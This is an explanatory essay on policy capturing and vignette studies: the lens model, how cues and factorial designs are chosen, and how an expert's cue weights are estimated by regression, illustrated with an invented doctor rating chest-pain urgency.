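# Policy capturing and vignette studies as a precedent for learning expert judgement from hypothetical cases

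## What policy capturing is and where it came from

Policy capturing is a method for estimating how much weight a person gives to each piece of information when making a judgement. An expert rates a series of cases, often several dozen. A researcher then fits a statistical model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the ratings from the facts in the cases. "Policy" here means a person's habitual way of combining information. Psychologists began this kind of work in the 1950s, and researchers have since used it to study doctors, weather forecasters, accountants and courtroom judges.

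Researchers used policy capturing because experts can usually judge a case far more easily than they can write down the rule they judge by. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had people estimate strangers' intelligence or sociability from profiles of scores. Even after using the scores a hundred times or more, the judges were rarely confident about which ones had mattered most to them.

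Records of past decisions are not enough to show which facts experts relied on either. Suppose a hospital's files show that doctors rushed most patients with an abnormal heart tracing into treatment. If most of those patients were also older, smoked, and described a crushing pain, the files fit several different rules equally well. Constructed cases avoid this problem because the researcher can pair an abnormal tracing with a young non-smoker as often as with an old smoker. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, recommend such cases when researchers know that several variables occur together and need to find out which of them have a causal effect.

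Files may also omit something the doctor reacted to, such as the patient's colour or tone of voice. Hoffman argued that as long as the information varies freely from one patient to the next, nobody can work out what each piece contributed to the judgement. A researcher therefore has to fix in advance everything the expert will see. This makes the task somewhat less realistic, and Hoffman expected some readers to object to that.

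### A doctor and four facts

In an invented example, a doctor rates patients with chest pain for urgency, from 0 (can safely wait) to 100 (needs treatment at once). Each case consists of four facts: the type of pain, the result of an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), the patient's age, and whether the patient smokes.

The doctor is the *judge*, the person whose ratings the researcher is studying. Each of the four facts is a *cue*. A *vignette* is a short written or tabulated case whose cue values the researcher sets, such as "a 58-year-old smoker with pressing chest pain and a normal ECG". The *criterion* is the true state or later outcome that the judge is trying to estimate. Here it might be whether the patient is having a heart attack, which the doctor can't observe directly.

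Suppose this doctor says that age counts for about as much as the ECG. That is a *stated weight*, the importance a judge says a cue has. The doctor then rates eighty vignettes. In the model fitted to those ratings, changing the ECG from normal to abnormal adds 35 points to the rating, while changing the age from 45 to 70 adds only 5. These figures are *revealed weights*, the model's estimates of how much each cue influences the ratings. The agreement between a judge's stated and revealed weights is called *self-insight*, and this doctor has little of it about age.

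### The lens model

The lens model behind much of this research comes from the study of vision. Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist, wanted to explain how people perceive an object's size or distance from only imperfect signs, such as the image on the retina. He drew these signs as a lens between the object and the perceiver. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, point out that the idea originally came from his colleague Fritz Heider, who sketched it in private notebooks. Heider had no interest in measurement, which was central for Brunswik.

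In the version that researchers now use, the cues stand in a column in the middle, with the criterion on the left and the judgement on the right. Lines connect each cue to both. For the invented doctor, the lines on the left show how the cues relate to the patient's condition. A heart attack tends to produce a certain kind of pain and certain changes on an ECG, though other conditions produce similar pain. The lines on the right show how the same pain and ECG raise or lower the doctor's urgency rating. Each cue therefore has two strengths, one for how closely it goes with the true state and one for how closely it goes with the rating. Further lines join the cues to one another, since smokers and non-smokers may differ in age, for example. A wide arc from the criterion to the judgement represents accuracy.

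In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) describe the judgement and the criterion as two separate functions of the same cues, with accuracy depending on how well the two functions match. This separates three reasons a judgement can be wrong. The doctor might give smoking a lot of weight when it is a weak predictor of who is having a heart attack. The doctor might also have sensible weights but apply them inconsistently, rating the same case 60 in the morning and 75 at night. Finally, the four cues might carry too little information for anyone to judge well.

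Only the left side of the drawing requires knowledge of the criterion, so a researcher with only vignettes and ratings can still estimate everything on the right side. Policy capturing usually estimates only the right side.

### From inkblots to an equation

In 1955, Kenneth Hammond applied his teacher Brunswik's lens model of perception to the judgements of clinical psychologists. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the two studies by Hammond's students that he drew on. In one, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach test, in which patients report what they see in inkblots. The patients had also taken a standard IQ test, which provided a criterion for the estimates. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the test scores was 0.47.

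For each clinician, Hammond then fitted a weighted sum of Rorschach scores to the IQ estimates for 39 of the patients, and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85, so the formulas matched the clinicians' estimates much more closely than the estimates matched the patients' IQs. The formulas also showed where some clinicians went wrong, with some relying on scores unrelated to IQ and others neglecting scores related to it. Hammond proposed that psychologists treat the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model" rather than as a reader of instruments.

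In the other study, clinicians judged from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, but nobody had an objective measure of the response to use as a criterion. Hammond could still compare the formula for a medic's judgements with the formula for a psychologist's and see where they agreed. Dhami and Mumpower trace policy capturing to this one-sided design, which has become the most common use of the lens model. Researchers sometimes choose it because no correct answer exists or because obtaining one would be unethical. Studies of hypothetical cases have to use it because invented patients have no outcomes.

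Hoffman argued in 1960 that a good fit, even a correlation of 0.85 or higher, does not show that the formula describes what goes on in the clinician's head. He borrowed a term from mineralogy to explain why. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, and calcite is called a *paramorph* of aragonite. The chemical formula is true of both minerals and helps predict how they behave in many tests, but it leaves out their structure. Hoffman called a fitted model of a judge "paramorphic" because it predicts the judgements without describing the mental process that produced them.

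His supporting argument is a piece of school algebra. Suppose a judge's ratings of cases with two cues, X and Y, fit the formula

J = X + Y

They will then fit this one exactly as well, as long as the total is not negative:

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so no number of ratings on such cases can show whether a person is adding or is squaring, multiplying and taking roots.

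Hoffman also had a real case in which two different models predicted a judge's ratings almost equally well. A counselling psychologist, whom he called D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and gave a long account of how he did it. D explained that some scores mattered only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model from that description, multiplying pairs of scores together and stretching extreme values. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum of the eight scores correlated 0.91. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he called it reckless to generalise from one person. By his own reasoning, the comparison can't show that D was adding the scores either, only that the model based on D's account predicted his ratings no better than a weighted sum.

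In 1964 three papers, two by Hammond and his colleagues and one by Ledyard Tucker, gave the lens model its mathematics. They produced the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into separate components. Emboldened by this success, Hammond and his co-authors went further than Hoffman had and wrote that clinicians' inferences were "nearly identical with the multiple-regression procedure", multiple regression being the standard technique for fitting a weighted sum. Hammond took this back in 1996, when he said he had overemphasised regression as a model of how people organise information. Hoffman's cautious reading has held up better than Hammond's claim, which was already hard to defend by 1996 and has become harder to defend since. Dhami and Mumpower note that researchers have captured judges' policies with much simpler rules, including some that rest on a single cue.

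The equation gave researchers a common way to compare studies. Karelaia and Hogarth collected the studies that reported its terms and found 78 works from 1954 to 2006, covering nearly 320,000 individual judgements. Their count excludes all studies without a criterion, and therefore policy capturing in the narrow sense.

### One method, several names

The name "policy capturing" comes from Lackland Air Force Base in Texas, not from Brunswik. In the 1950s, the personnel researchers Joe Ward, Ray Christal and Bob Bottenberg wanted to assign people to jobs by linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best allocation. They needed a table of what each person would be worth in each job, but everyone they spoke to said that nobody knew those values. The researchers replied that, if so, the Air Force could assign people at random and do without its career counsellors. Since the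 counsellors were presumably doing better than that, the researchers fitted a regression to their decisions and filled the table with its predictions. Ward gave this account in a 1995 message, preserved in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*.

The Air Force work used invented cases from early on. Jim Naylor, another of the correspondents, remembered the term "policy capturing" first appearing in print in a 1964 report on how supervisors rated simulated workers. Hammond's clinicians, by contrast, had judged the records of real patients.

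The term "judgement analysis" came from the same laboratory, where it named a technique for grouping judges with similar policies. Psychologists in Brunswik's tradition later adopted the term. One of them, Tom Stewart, said his dislike of the older name, "policy capturing", peaked at a meeting where a colleague doodled a stick figure chasing a "policy" with a butterfly net. Stewart would now reserve "judgement analysis" for work that studies both sides of the lens, on tasks familiar to the judge, and use "policy capturing" for regression on the judge's side alone. Naylor also thought the two names were not interchangeable, but he still used "judgement analysis" to mean the sorting technique. Researchers have never kept to either distinction. Ray Cooksey titled his textbook *Judgment Analysis* to promote that name, but admitted in the Brunswik Society exchange that its fourth chapter is called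 "Capturing Judgment Policies".

Sociologists developed nearly the same design from a different starting point. According to a talk announcement from NYU Shanghai, it began when Paul Lazarsfeld, commenting on his student Peter Rossi's dissertation, discussed showing people vignettes of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi developed this into the *factorial survey*. *Vignette Analysis* (Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022) describes it as an experimental design placed inside a sample survey. The respondents are often members of the public, and the aim is to learn what a population considers fair, serious or acceptable.

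*Conjoint analysis* is the marketing version of policy capturing. *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) traces the term to mathematical psychology in the 1960s and its modern meaning to a 1971 paper by Paul Green and Vithala Rao. Companies liked the method because customers could rate cars or hotels on paper before anyone built them. Political scientists took it up later. In Bansak and colleagues' own example, 503 people each compared fifteen pairs of hypothetical presidential candidates, and they estimated how much each attribute raised or lowered a candidate's appeal on average across respondents.

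Aguinis and Bradley regard policy capturing and conjoint analysis as virtually the same, and the two do share the same logic. In practice, they differ in whose weights they estimate. Policy capturing traditionally produces a separate equation for each judge, which requires many ratings from each person. A survey that estimates an average over hundreds of people needs fewer ratings from each, but the average may not describe any single respondent well. Policy capturing, the older approach, is therefore the relevant one for learning how a particular doctor thinks.

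### Cases that never happened

Developers of machine-learning systems also put made-up cases in front of experts. A *label* is the answer a person attaches to an input so that a model can learn to give the same answer. A *counterfactual input* is a case made by changing one or more features of an existing case and leaving the rest alone. For example, a developer might take the file of a 58-year-old smoker with a normal ECG, change the ECG to abnormal, and ask the doctor for a new urgency rating.

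Policy capturing parallels this method exactly in one respect. In both, an expert labels an input that did not occur, and someone fits a model to the labels. These inputs have no outcomes, so nobody can look up whether the patient with the altered ECG was having a heart attack, because there was no such patient. The model learns from the doctor's judgement, and the data contain no true diagnosis.

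Policy capturing usually fits a model to describe the judge, whereas a machine-learning developer wants a model that predicts judgements on new cases and may have no interest in the judge. The Air Force researchers' aim was closer to the developer's, since they needed a completed table from their counsellors. Hoffman's point about equivalent models matters more for the developer's purpose. His two formulas agree when X + Y is zero or more, but differ below zero because a square root is never negative. For a total of −3, the first gives −3 and the second gives 3. A psychologist summarising ratings of cases with positive totals can use either formula. A developer who picks the wrong one for a predictor trained on such cases will match every label in the training data, but the predictor will be wrong whenever the total is negative.

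## Choosing the cues and building the cases

The choice of cases limits which of a judge's weights a researcher can estimate. If every patient in a set of vignettes has the same ECG result, the ratings can't show how much the ECG matters to the doctor. If every smoker in the set is also old, the vignettes are no better than hospital files for separating the effect of smoking from that of age. Both mistakes are made when building the cases, and no later analysis of the ratings can correct them.

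### Finding the cues

Researchers usually list candidate cues by interviewing people who do the job, reading records of past cases or watching the work. Interviews are quick, but experts can name only the facts they know they use, and Hoffman's judges were unsure which facts they used. Watching the work can reveal some of what records omit, but it takes many hours.

*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies, 98 of which used invented cases. Researchers worked from published literature alone in 32 of those 98 studies, relied on interviews or pilot studies in 23, and did not analyse the task in 16.

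In a 1987 study of road safety by Hammond and his co-workers, safety experts named ten cues that anyone judging a road would need, such as lane width. The researchers took eight of these from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes of each road. They also had seven years of accident rates for the 40 highways. Before the 21 engineers in the study judged any of the highways, the researchers knew how the cues varied, which ones were correlated and how well each predicted accidents.

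Tom Stewart advised researchers in 1988 to keep the number of cues as small as possible, since every added cue requires more cases. But experienced judges notice when something they rely on is missing, and they may guess it from the cues they have. In an example from Dhami and colleagues, a court judge deciding on bail doesn't know the defendant's ties to the community and goes by age instead, because the two seem related. A model fitted to such decisions would give age a large weight, part of which belongs to the missing cue. Researchers can't detect this from the ratings alone, so it is worth asking judges afterwards what else they wanted to know.

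The form of a cue matters too. A vignette can give a patient's age as "70" or as "elderly", and it can include the ECG tracing or just the word "abnormal". If it gives only the word, it can't reveal that a doctor misreads tracings. Dhami and colleagues favour the original units, citing evidence that the form of a cue may affect its weight, but in 72 of the 98 studies the researchers had already interpreted the cues for the judge.

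In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged 60 job applicants from either real résumés or matching profiles. When judging from profiles, recruiters agreed more with one another, gave more favourable ratings and used the cues differently. The fitted models also explained more of the variation in their ratings, so a good fit can come partly from the tidiness of the cases.

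Tables seem to work better than running text for presenting cases. Verneuer-Emre and colleagues describe a replication that reached this conclusion for conjoint designs. They also describe an experiment on fear of crime in which replacing written vignettes with photographs made little difference, except for features of the setting such as darkness.

### Setting the levels

To measure a straight-line effect, the levels of a cue should be far apart. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, illustrates this with two lines of different slope that cross in the middle. A rating taken at either end helps show which line is right, but a rating taken at the crossing point doesn't. In the invented example, raising the patient's age from 45 to 70 adds 5 points to the doctor's urgency rating. If the vignettes had used ages 55 and 60, the same doctor would have added about one point,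 which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the ratings, and age would look irrelevant.

However, two levels aren't enough to detect a curve. A doctor who ignores age until 65 and then adds 5 points will give the same ratings at 45 and 70 as a doctor who adds a fifth of a point for every year. McClelland notes that the middle value, which is useless for measuring the slope, is the most useful for telling such patterns apart. Adding a third age would increase the invented doctor's sixteen combinations to 24. A researcher who leaves out the extra eight cases has to assume a straight line and can't use the ratings to check that assumption.

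### Combining the levels

A *full factorial* design contains every combination of the cues' levels. Aguinis and Bradley describe a study by Skarlicki and Turner that used 32 fictitious job applicants, who differed on five characteristics with two levels each (2⁵ = 32). Every level of one cue appears equally often with every level of another, so the cues are uncorrelated, and adding or dropping one cue from a linear model leaves the other weights unchanged. The design also lets the researcher test for *interactions*, where the effect of one cue depends on another. For example, an abnormal ECG might alarm a doctor more in an old patient than in a young one. The drawback is that the number of cases grows quickly. Four cues with three levels each make 81 cases, and eleven cues with two levels each make 2,048.

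A *fractional factorial* design uses a carefully chosen part of the full set. For the invented doctor, let each cue be +1 at its more worrying level and −1 at the other, and keep only the eight cases in which the four numbers multiply to +1. The cues are still uncorrelated, with half the work. But in every one of those eight cases,

pain × ECG = age × smoking

A doctor who is especially alarmed by the combination of pressing pain and an abnormal ECG will therefore produce the same pattern of ratings as one who is especially alarmed by old smokers. Statisticians call these two interactions *confounded*, and they grade designs by *resolution*. This design has resolution IV, which means that two-cue interactions can't distort the weights of single cues but can be mistaken for one another. A resolution V design also separates two-cue interactions from one another.

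Verneuer-Emre and colleagues report Julia Kleinewiese's advice to make resolution V the standard where possible. With four two-level cues, that requires all sixteen combinations. The researcher can add a fifth two-level cue without adding cases, because half of the 32 combinations are then enough.

Factorial surveys often have far too many combinations of cue values for one person to rate, so researchers can draw a separate random sample of vignettes for each respondent. Chance correlations between cues in these samples largely cancel out over several hundred respondents, but not when there is only one expert. In a random draw of sixteen cases, the correlation between two unrelated cues has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so with four cues, at least one of the six pairs will probably correlate at 0.3 or more.

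Instead of sampling cases at random, researchers can have a computer search for a good set. A common score for such sets is *D-efficiency*, which reaches 100 when the cues are uncorrelated and each cue's levels appear equally often. Kleinewiese looked for the smallest sets that scored above 90.

### What correlated cues cost

Suppose that the invented doctor's hospital also measures two blood markers of heart damage, and that the two correlate at 0.9 in its records. A researcher who samples cases from those records will get much less precise weights for the markers. Compared with uncorrelated cues of the same spread, the variance of each estimated weight grows by the factor

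1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two cues. At 0.9 this is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, grows by a factor of 2.3. With more than two cues, r² becomes the share of one cue's variance that all the others together can predict.

| Correlation between two cues | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | Ratings needed to match 32 with uncorrelated cues |
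|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 43 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 169 |

For example, if each marker is either high or normal, and half the patients are high on each, a correlation of 0.9 means that the markers agree in 95 patients out of 100. Only the patients whose markers disagree show which one the doctor relies on, and 32 files will contain one or two of them. A factorial set of 32 would contain sixteen. With so few of these patients, the estimated weights change sharply when the researcher removes a few cases, and often one marker seems to matter a great deal and the other hardly at all. The model may still predict the ratings well, because the markers usually agree and its predictions change little whichever one it weights more heavily.

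As the table shows, moderate correlations between cues add little to the variance of the estimated weights. In McClelland's example of the inefficiency of natural cases, two cues correlate at about 0.3, which by itself raises the variance by only a tenth. Natural cases are inefficient mainly because most of them lie close to the average. Cases placed two standard deviations either side of the average reduce the variance of an estimated weight to a quarter of what it would be with the same number of randomly sampled cases.

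High correlations between cues also hide disagreement between experts. If one doctor goes only by the first blood marker and another only by the second, their ratings will correlate at 0.9 on the hospital's patients and at zero on a factorial set. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu analysed mathematically what makes judges agree and found that the correlation between cues is central. McClelland makes the same point about graduate admissions. Committee members will easily agree about an applicant with high test scores and high grades, but their differences show when an applicant has a high test score and mediocre grades.

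Correlation between cues also changes some measures of a cue's importance, even when the judge's rule stays the same. A *raw* weight is the number of points that one unit of the cue adds to the rating, whereas a *standardised* weight measures both the cue and the rating in standard deviations. For a judge who adds two cues of equal spread, each standardised weight is 0.71 if the cues are uncorrelated and 0.51 if they correlate at 0.9. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) captured the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation. The standardised weights changed significantly between patterns, but the raw weights did not. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a small change in the raw weights, but the result is a reason to compare raw weights when two studies used different sets of cases.

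### Cases that nobody has met

Brunswik objected to factorial designs in principle. He believed that people learn from experience which cues occur together, and substitute one for another when the usual one is missing or unreliable. Cases that break up the natural pattern remove the conditions in which this skill works. He proposed *representative design* instead, in which the cues have the same ranges and correlations as in the cases the judge meets in life.

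He preferred random sampling. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks, stopping her 180 times at random moments to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Hammond later suggested a more practical version, in which the researcher invents cases but gives them the statistical properties of real ones.

Dhami and colleagues found that 76 of the 98 studies with invented cases used factorial designs and ten used representative designs. Researchers who cited Brunswik or his followers used factorial designs about as often as other researchers did. Only two of the 76 factorial studies screened out unrealistic cases.

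McClelland argues for efficiency but concedes that it leads to absurd cases. The two most informative applicants for comparing the weights of test scores and grades would be one with a perfect 1600 on the entrance test and a grade average of zero, and one with a score of 400 and a perfect average of 4. He warns that experts judge such cases arbitrarily and may dismiss the whole task as irrelevant. One way for the researcher to notice this is to have a judge rate the same odd case twice, because the two answers are likely to be quite different.

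It is unclear whether less extreme mismatches also change how people judge. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared policies captured with representative and unrepresentative cases, with mixed results. Several of the nine compared invented cases with real decisions, which differ in far more than the correlations between cues.

Moore and Holbrook's 1990 comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of correlations between cues. In two sessions a month apart, 62 business students rated how likely they were to buy each of 18 hypothetical cars described by five cues. The cues were uncorrelated in one session, and in the other the same cars were altered so that the cues correlated in plausible ways. The weights of two cues differed significantly between the sets, but the models fitted to each set predicted the students' ratings of 17 further cars equally well. This was a mild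 test, because the altered correlations were still weaker than those among real cars.

A study of pig breeding found a more dramatic difference, but it used too few photographs to show which cues the experts relied on when judging them. Phelps and Shanteau had seven livestock experts rate 64 pigs described on paper by eleven cues and, two months later, eight pigs shown in photographs. The fitted models contained nine to eleven significant cues for the paper pigs and fewer than three for the photographs. Eight ratings are too few to estimate eleven weights, so the experts may have used cues in the photographs that the models did not detect.

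In another experiment, Hammond and Stewart taught students to estimate foreign investment in fictitious countries from two cues. Five of the eight students who then judged a factorial set followed curved rules, compared with none of the eight who kept seeing cases like those in their training. The unfamiliar combinations may have changed how the students judged. The familiar cases may also have been too alike to reveal a curve. McClelland notes that random samples from a normal distribution are usually very poor for detecting one.

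Dhami's own experiment, which she reported in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2002* (2002), is the clearest evidence for Brunswik's position. Students judged both real flats from a university housing list and invented flats with uncorrelated cues. They used fewer cues for the invented flats and weighted the most important cues differently. The policies captured from the invented flats poorly predicted the same students' judgements of the real ones.

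These experiments show that the weights can shift with the design, but they don't show a consistent direction. Dhami's students seemed to use fewer cues on factorial cases, while the pig experts seemed to use more. A researcher who wants to apply a captured policy to ordinary cases should therefore test the model on some of them.

Dhami and colleagues think the best evidence for representative sampling comes from research on overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that people answering selected general-knowledge questions were right 52.9% of the time but 66.7% confident on average. On questions about randomly sampled German cities, they were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern, with overconfidence close to zero for representative questions. But Josh Klayman reported in a 1995 Brunswik Society newsletter that he and his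 colleagues still found miscalibration with representatively sampled questions, which depended strongly on the questions' difficulty. These studies concern confidence and accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about cue weights.

A compromise often loses relatively little precision. If one pairing of two levels is impossible, the researcher can drop the four of the sixteen cases that contain it. The two cues then correlate at 0.5, and the variance of their weights doubles, including the effect of having fewer cases. This is still much less than the fivefold increase from sampling records with a correlation of 0.9. McClelland also suggests starting with a representative sample and adding a few extreme but believable cases. A researcher who has fitted a model to efficient cases can apply it to a representative set to estimate its performance there.

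### How many cases, and how many twice

Studies with invented cases typically use about fifty, according to Dhami and colleagues, though the number ranges from four to 250. Jim Holzworth described examples of similar size in the 1995 newsletter, including one with 60 shoplifting cases and nine cues and another with 50 job advertisements and six cues. More cases make the weights more precise, but precision grows only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving a standard error takes four times as many.

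Judges' patience limits the number of cases. McClelland thinks representative designs for complex tasks need more judgements than busy professionals will tolerate. *Not Bored Yet* reports that surveys in some fields ask each person to make up to twenty choices, and that critics of the practice often cite a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, which found that errors increased as respondents went on. Tired judges can also fall back on the one or two cues they find easiest to use. A researcher can look for both problems by fitting separate models to the first and second halves of the ratings.

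Some of the cases should be exact repeats. Without them, a poor fit could mean either that the judge is inconsistent or that the judge is following a rule the model misses. Two ratings of the same case differ only because the judge is inconsistent, whatever rule the judge is using. But each repeat takes the place of a new case, and a judge who recognises one may copy the earlier answer and appear more consistent than they are. Spacing the repeats well apart reduces that risk.

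Most researchers skip this check or don't report it. Zhu (2021) found that only 164 of 955 policy-capturing studies gave a *test-retest reliability*, the correlation between a judge's first and second ratings. The average in those 164 was 0.78. At that level, averaging two ratings of each case would raise the reliability to about 0.88.

### The response scale and the order

Most researchers ask for a rating on a continuous scale because it suits regression. Ray Cooksey recommends using the units of the criterion, so that experts don't have to translate their judgement into an unfamiliar scale. Dhami and colleagues criticise a study in which doctors said how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol drug, when in practice a doctor either prescribes it or doesn't. A yes-or-no answer is more natural here, but it carries less information, so the researcher needs more cases.

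A coarse scale may miss small differences in judgement. Holzworth and two colleagues showed 120 baseball fans 37 announcements of games during a labour dispute and asked which of five activities they would do, from reading about the game to attending it. Forty fans gave the same response to every announcement, which left no variation for a model to explain. They may not have cared about the cues, or the five activities may have been too far apart to show that they did. A scale's upper limit can also distort the results. If the invented doctor gives every patient with an abnormal ECG a rating of 98, old age can't add 5 more points, and the result looks like an interaction between age and ECG.

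The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Holzworth and Nancy Carrafiello had people judge how severely to punish shoplifters and how much sympathy they felt for them. People chose milder punishments when they rated sympathy first or at the same time. The order had less effect on the sympathy ratings. Researchers usually shuffle the cases separately for each judge so that the order of the cases doesn't favour any one cue.

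The introduction to the task also affects people's judgements. Terry Connolly and Joydeep Srivastava gave people the same product ratings but varied the accompanying text, which presented the attributes either as signs of an underlying quality or as parts that made up the whole. A broken ashtray in a new car, for example, is a small defect in itself but may also be a sign of careless work elsewhere. People combined the ratings differently depending on the text.

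### Laying out the invented doctor's cases

The invented doctor can do a shorter task than the eighty vignettes imagined earlier. Four cues with two levels each give sixteen combinations, all of which could occur in a real emergency department. The doctor rates each combination twice on the scale from 0 to 100, for a total of 32 ratings. The sixteen cases appear in one random order and then in another, with at least six other cases between the two ratings of the same case.

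| Case | Pain | ECG | Age | Smoker | Place in first round | Place in second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stabbing | Normal | 45 | No | 7 | 25 |
| 2 | Stabbing | Normal | 45 | Yes | 12 | 19 |
| 3 | Stabbing | Normal | 70 | No | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | Stabbing | Normal | 70 | Yes | 15 | 22 |
| 5 | Stabbing | Abnormal | 45 | No | 10 | 17 |
| 6 | Stabbing | Abnormal | 45 | Yes | 1 | 28 |
| 7 | Stabbing | Abnormal | 70 | No | 14 | 24 |
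| 8 | Stabbing | Abnormal | 70 | Yes | 5 | 32 |
| 9 | Pressing | Normal | 45 | No | 16 | 27 |
| 10 | Pressing | Normal | 45 | Yes | 8 | 21 |
| 11 | Pressing | Normal | 70 | No | 11 | 18 |
| 12 | Pressing | Normal | 70 | Yes | 4 | 31 |
| 13 | Pressing | Abnormal | 45 | No | 2 | 26 |
| 14 | Pressing | Abnormal | 45 | Yes | 9 | 20 |
| 15 | Pressing | Abnormal | 70 | No | 6 | 29 |
| 16 | Pressing | Abnormal | 70 | Yes | 13 | 23 |

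Each cue is at its more worrying level in half of the ratings, so the effect of an abnormal ECG is the average of sixteen ratings minus the average of the other sixteen. If the doctor's ratings of the same case vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of each effect is 10 × √(1/16 + 1/16), or about 3.5 points. An ECG effect of 35 points is ten times that, so 32 ratings are ample to detect it. An age effect of 5 points is only 1.4 times the standard error, too small to distinguish reliably from no effect. Five ratings of each case, eighty in all, would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points, just enough to make a 5-point effect statistically significant by the usual standard.

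## Estimating an expert's weights from the ratings

After the invented doctor has rated the sixteen cases twice, the researcher has 32 ratings from which to estimate a weight for each cue. Multiple regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted ratings.

### Fitting the model

The researcher codes the cues as before, with +1 for the more worrying level (pressing pain, abnormal ECG, age 70, smoker) and −1 for the other. To see how well the method works, it helps to know the right answer in advance. Suppose, then, that the invented doctor follows this rule, which replaces the figures used earlier:

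rating = 50 + 15 × pain + 10 × ECG + 4 × age + 1 × smoking + random error

The random error has a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units, so an abnormal ECG adds 20 points to the rating, pressing pain adds 30, the older age adds 8 and smoking adds 2. The most alarming case averages 80 and the least alarming 20, so the random error seldom pushes a rating past either end of the scale.

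With a balanced set of cases, each weight is half of the cue's effect, which is the difference between two averages of sixteen ratings. When cues are correlated, software has to solve for all the weights together, but each weight is still the predicted change in the rating when its cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

Because of the random error, the estimates won't land exactly on 15, 10, 4 and 1. Each has a standard error of 10.7/√32, or about 1.9, so roughly two-thirds of the time an estimate falls within 1.9 of the true weight. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, sets out what the standard error depends on in general:

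SE = (s_Y / s_X) × √[ (1 − R²_Y) / ((1 − R²_X)(m − k − 1)) ]

Here s_Y and s_X are the standard deviations of the ratings and of the cue, R²_Y is the share of the ratings' variance that the model explains, and R²_X is the share of the cue's variance that the other cues predict. There are m cases and k cues. A more consistent judge therefore makes the estimated weights more precise, as do the larger and better-spread sets of cases discussed earlier.

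The model's fit also measures the judge's steadiness. The invented doctor's cues are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so each adds the square of its weight to the variance of the ratings: 225 + 100 + 16 + 1 = 342. Random error adds 10.7², or about 114, for a total of 456. The cues account for 342/456, or 0.75, of the variance. The square root of this, 0.87, is the multiple correlation between the cues and the ratings, called the doctor's *consistency* and written Rs.

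A model fitted to a single set of 32 ratings will usually look more accurate than it is. Its weights reflect both the doctor's rule and the errors in those ratings, so on average it will explain about 79% of the variance in them but about 71% in a new round of ratings. Researchers can measure this drop by leaving some cases out of the fit and then predicting them. They should leave out both ratings of a case together, because otherwise a flexible model can reproduce the rating it was fitted to. Beckstead considers predicting new judgements the true test of which model of a judge is best.

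The researcher should also look at the *residuals*, the actual ratings minus the predicted ones. If they are mostly positive for cases with both pressing pain and an abnormal ECG, and for cases with neither, the doctor may be reacting to the combination. The researcher can check this by adding a pain × ECG column and estimating its weight like any other. For a cue with three or more levels, adding a squared column checks whether the cue's relationship to the ratings is curved. Residuals that grow over the session suggest the doctor was getting tired.

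The repeated cases show how much of the remaining variance is random. If the doctor adds up the cues exactly as in the rule, the two rounds of ratings should correlate at about 0.75, the share of variance that the weighted sum explains. If they correlate at 0.90 instead, 90% of the variance is systematic, and the extra 15% comes from something the doctor does regularly that the model has missed.

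### How much a cue matters

The same fitted model can make a cue look more or less important, depending on how the researcher expresses its weight.

| Cue | Raw weight | Standardised weight | Standardised weights, rescaled to add to 100 | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 15 | 0.70 | 50 | 66% |
| ECG | 10 | 0.47 | 33 | 29% |
| Age | 4 | 0.19 | 13 | 5% |
| Smoking | 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3% |

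Pain has almost four times the weight of age but explains fourteen times as much variance, because the variance explained depends on the square of the weight. Someone who reads only the last column might conclude that this doctor hardly considers age, but being 70 instead of 45 adds 8 points to the rating.

Slovic (1968) ran into this problem in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, which had two stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies on a nine-point scale from a strong recommendation not to buy to a strong recommendation to buy. Eleven two-level factors described each company, such as whether its profit margin was rising or falling. For one broker, good near-term prospects raised the average rating by 2.17 points, and a rising "support trend", a line through recent low points in the share price, raised it by 0.45. The first effect was about five times the second, but it explained 22 times as much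 of the variance (33% versus 1.5%).

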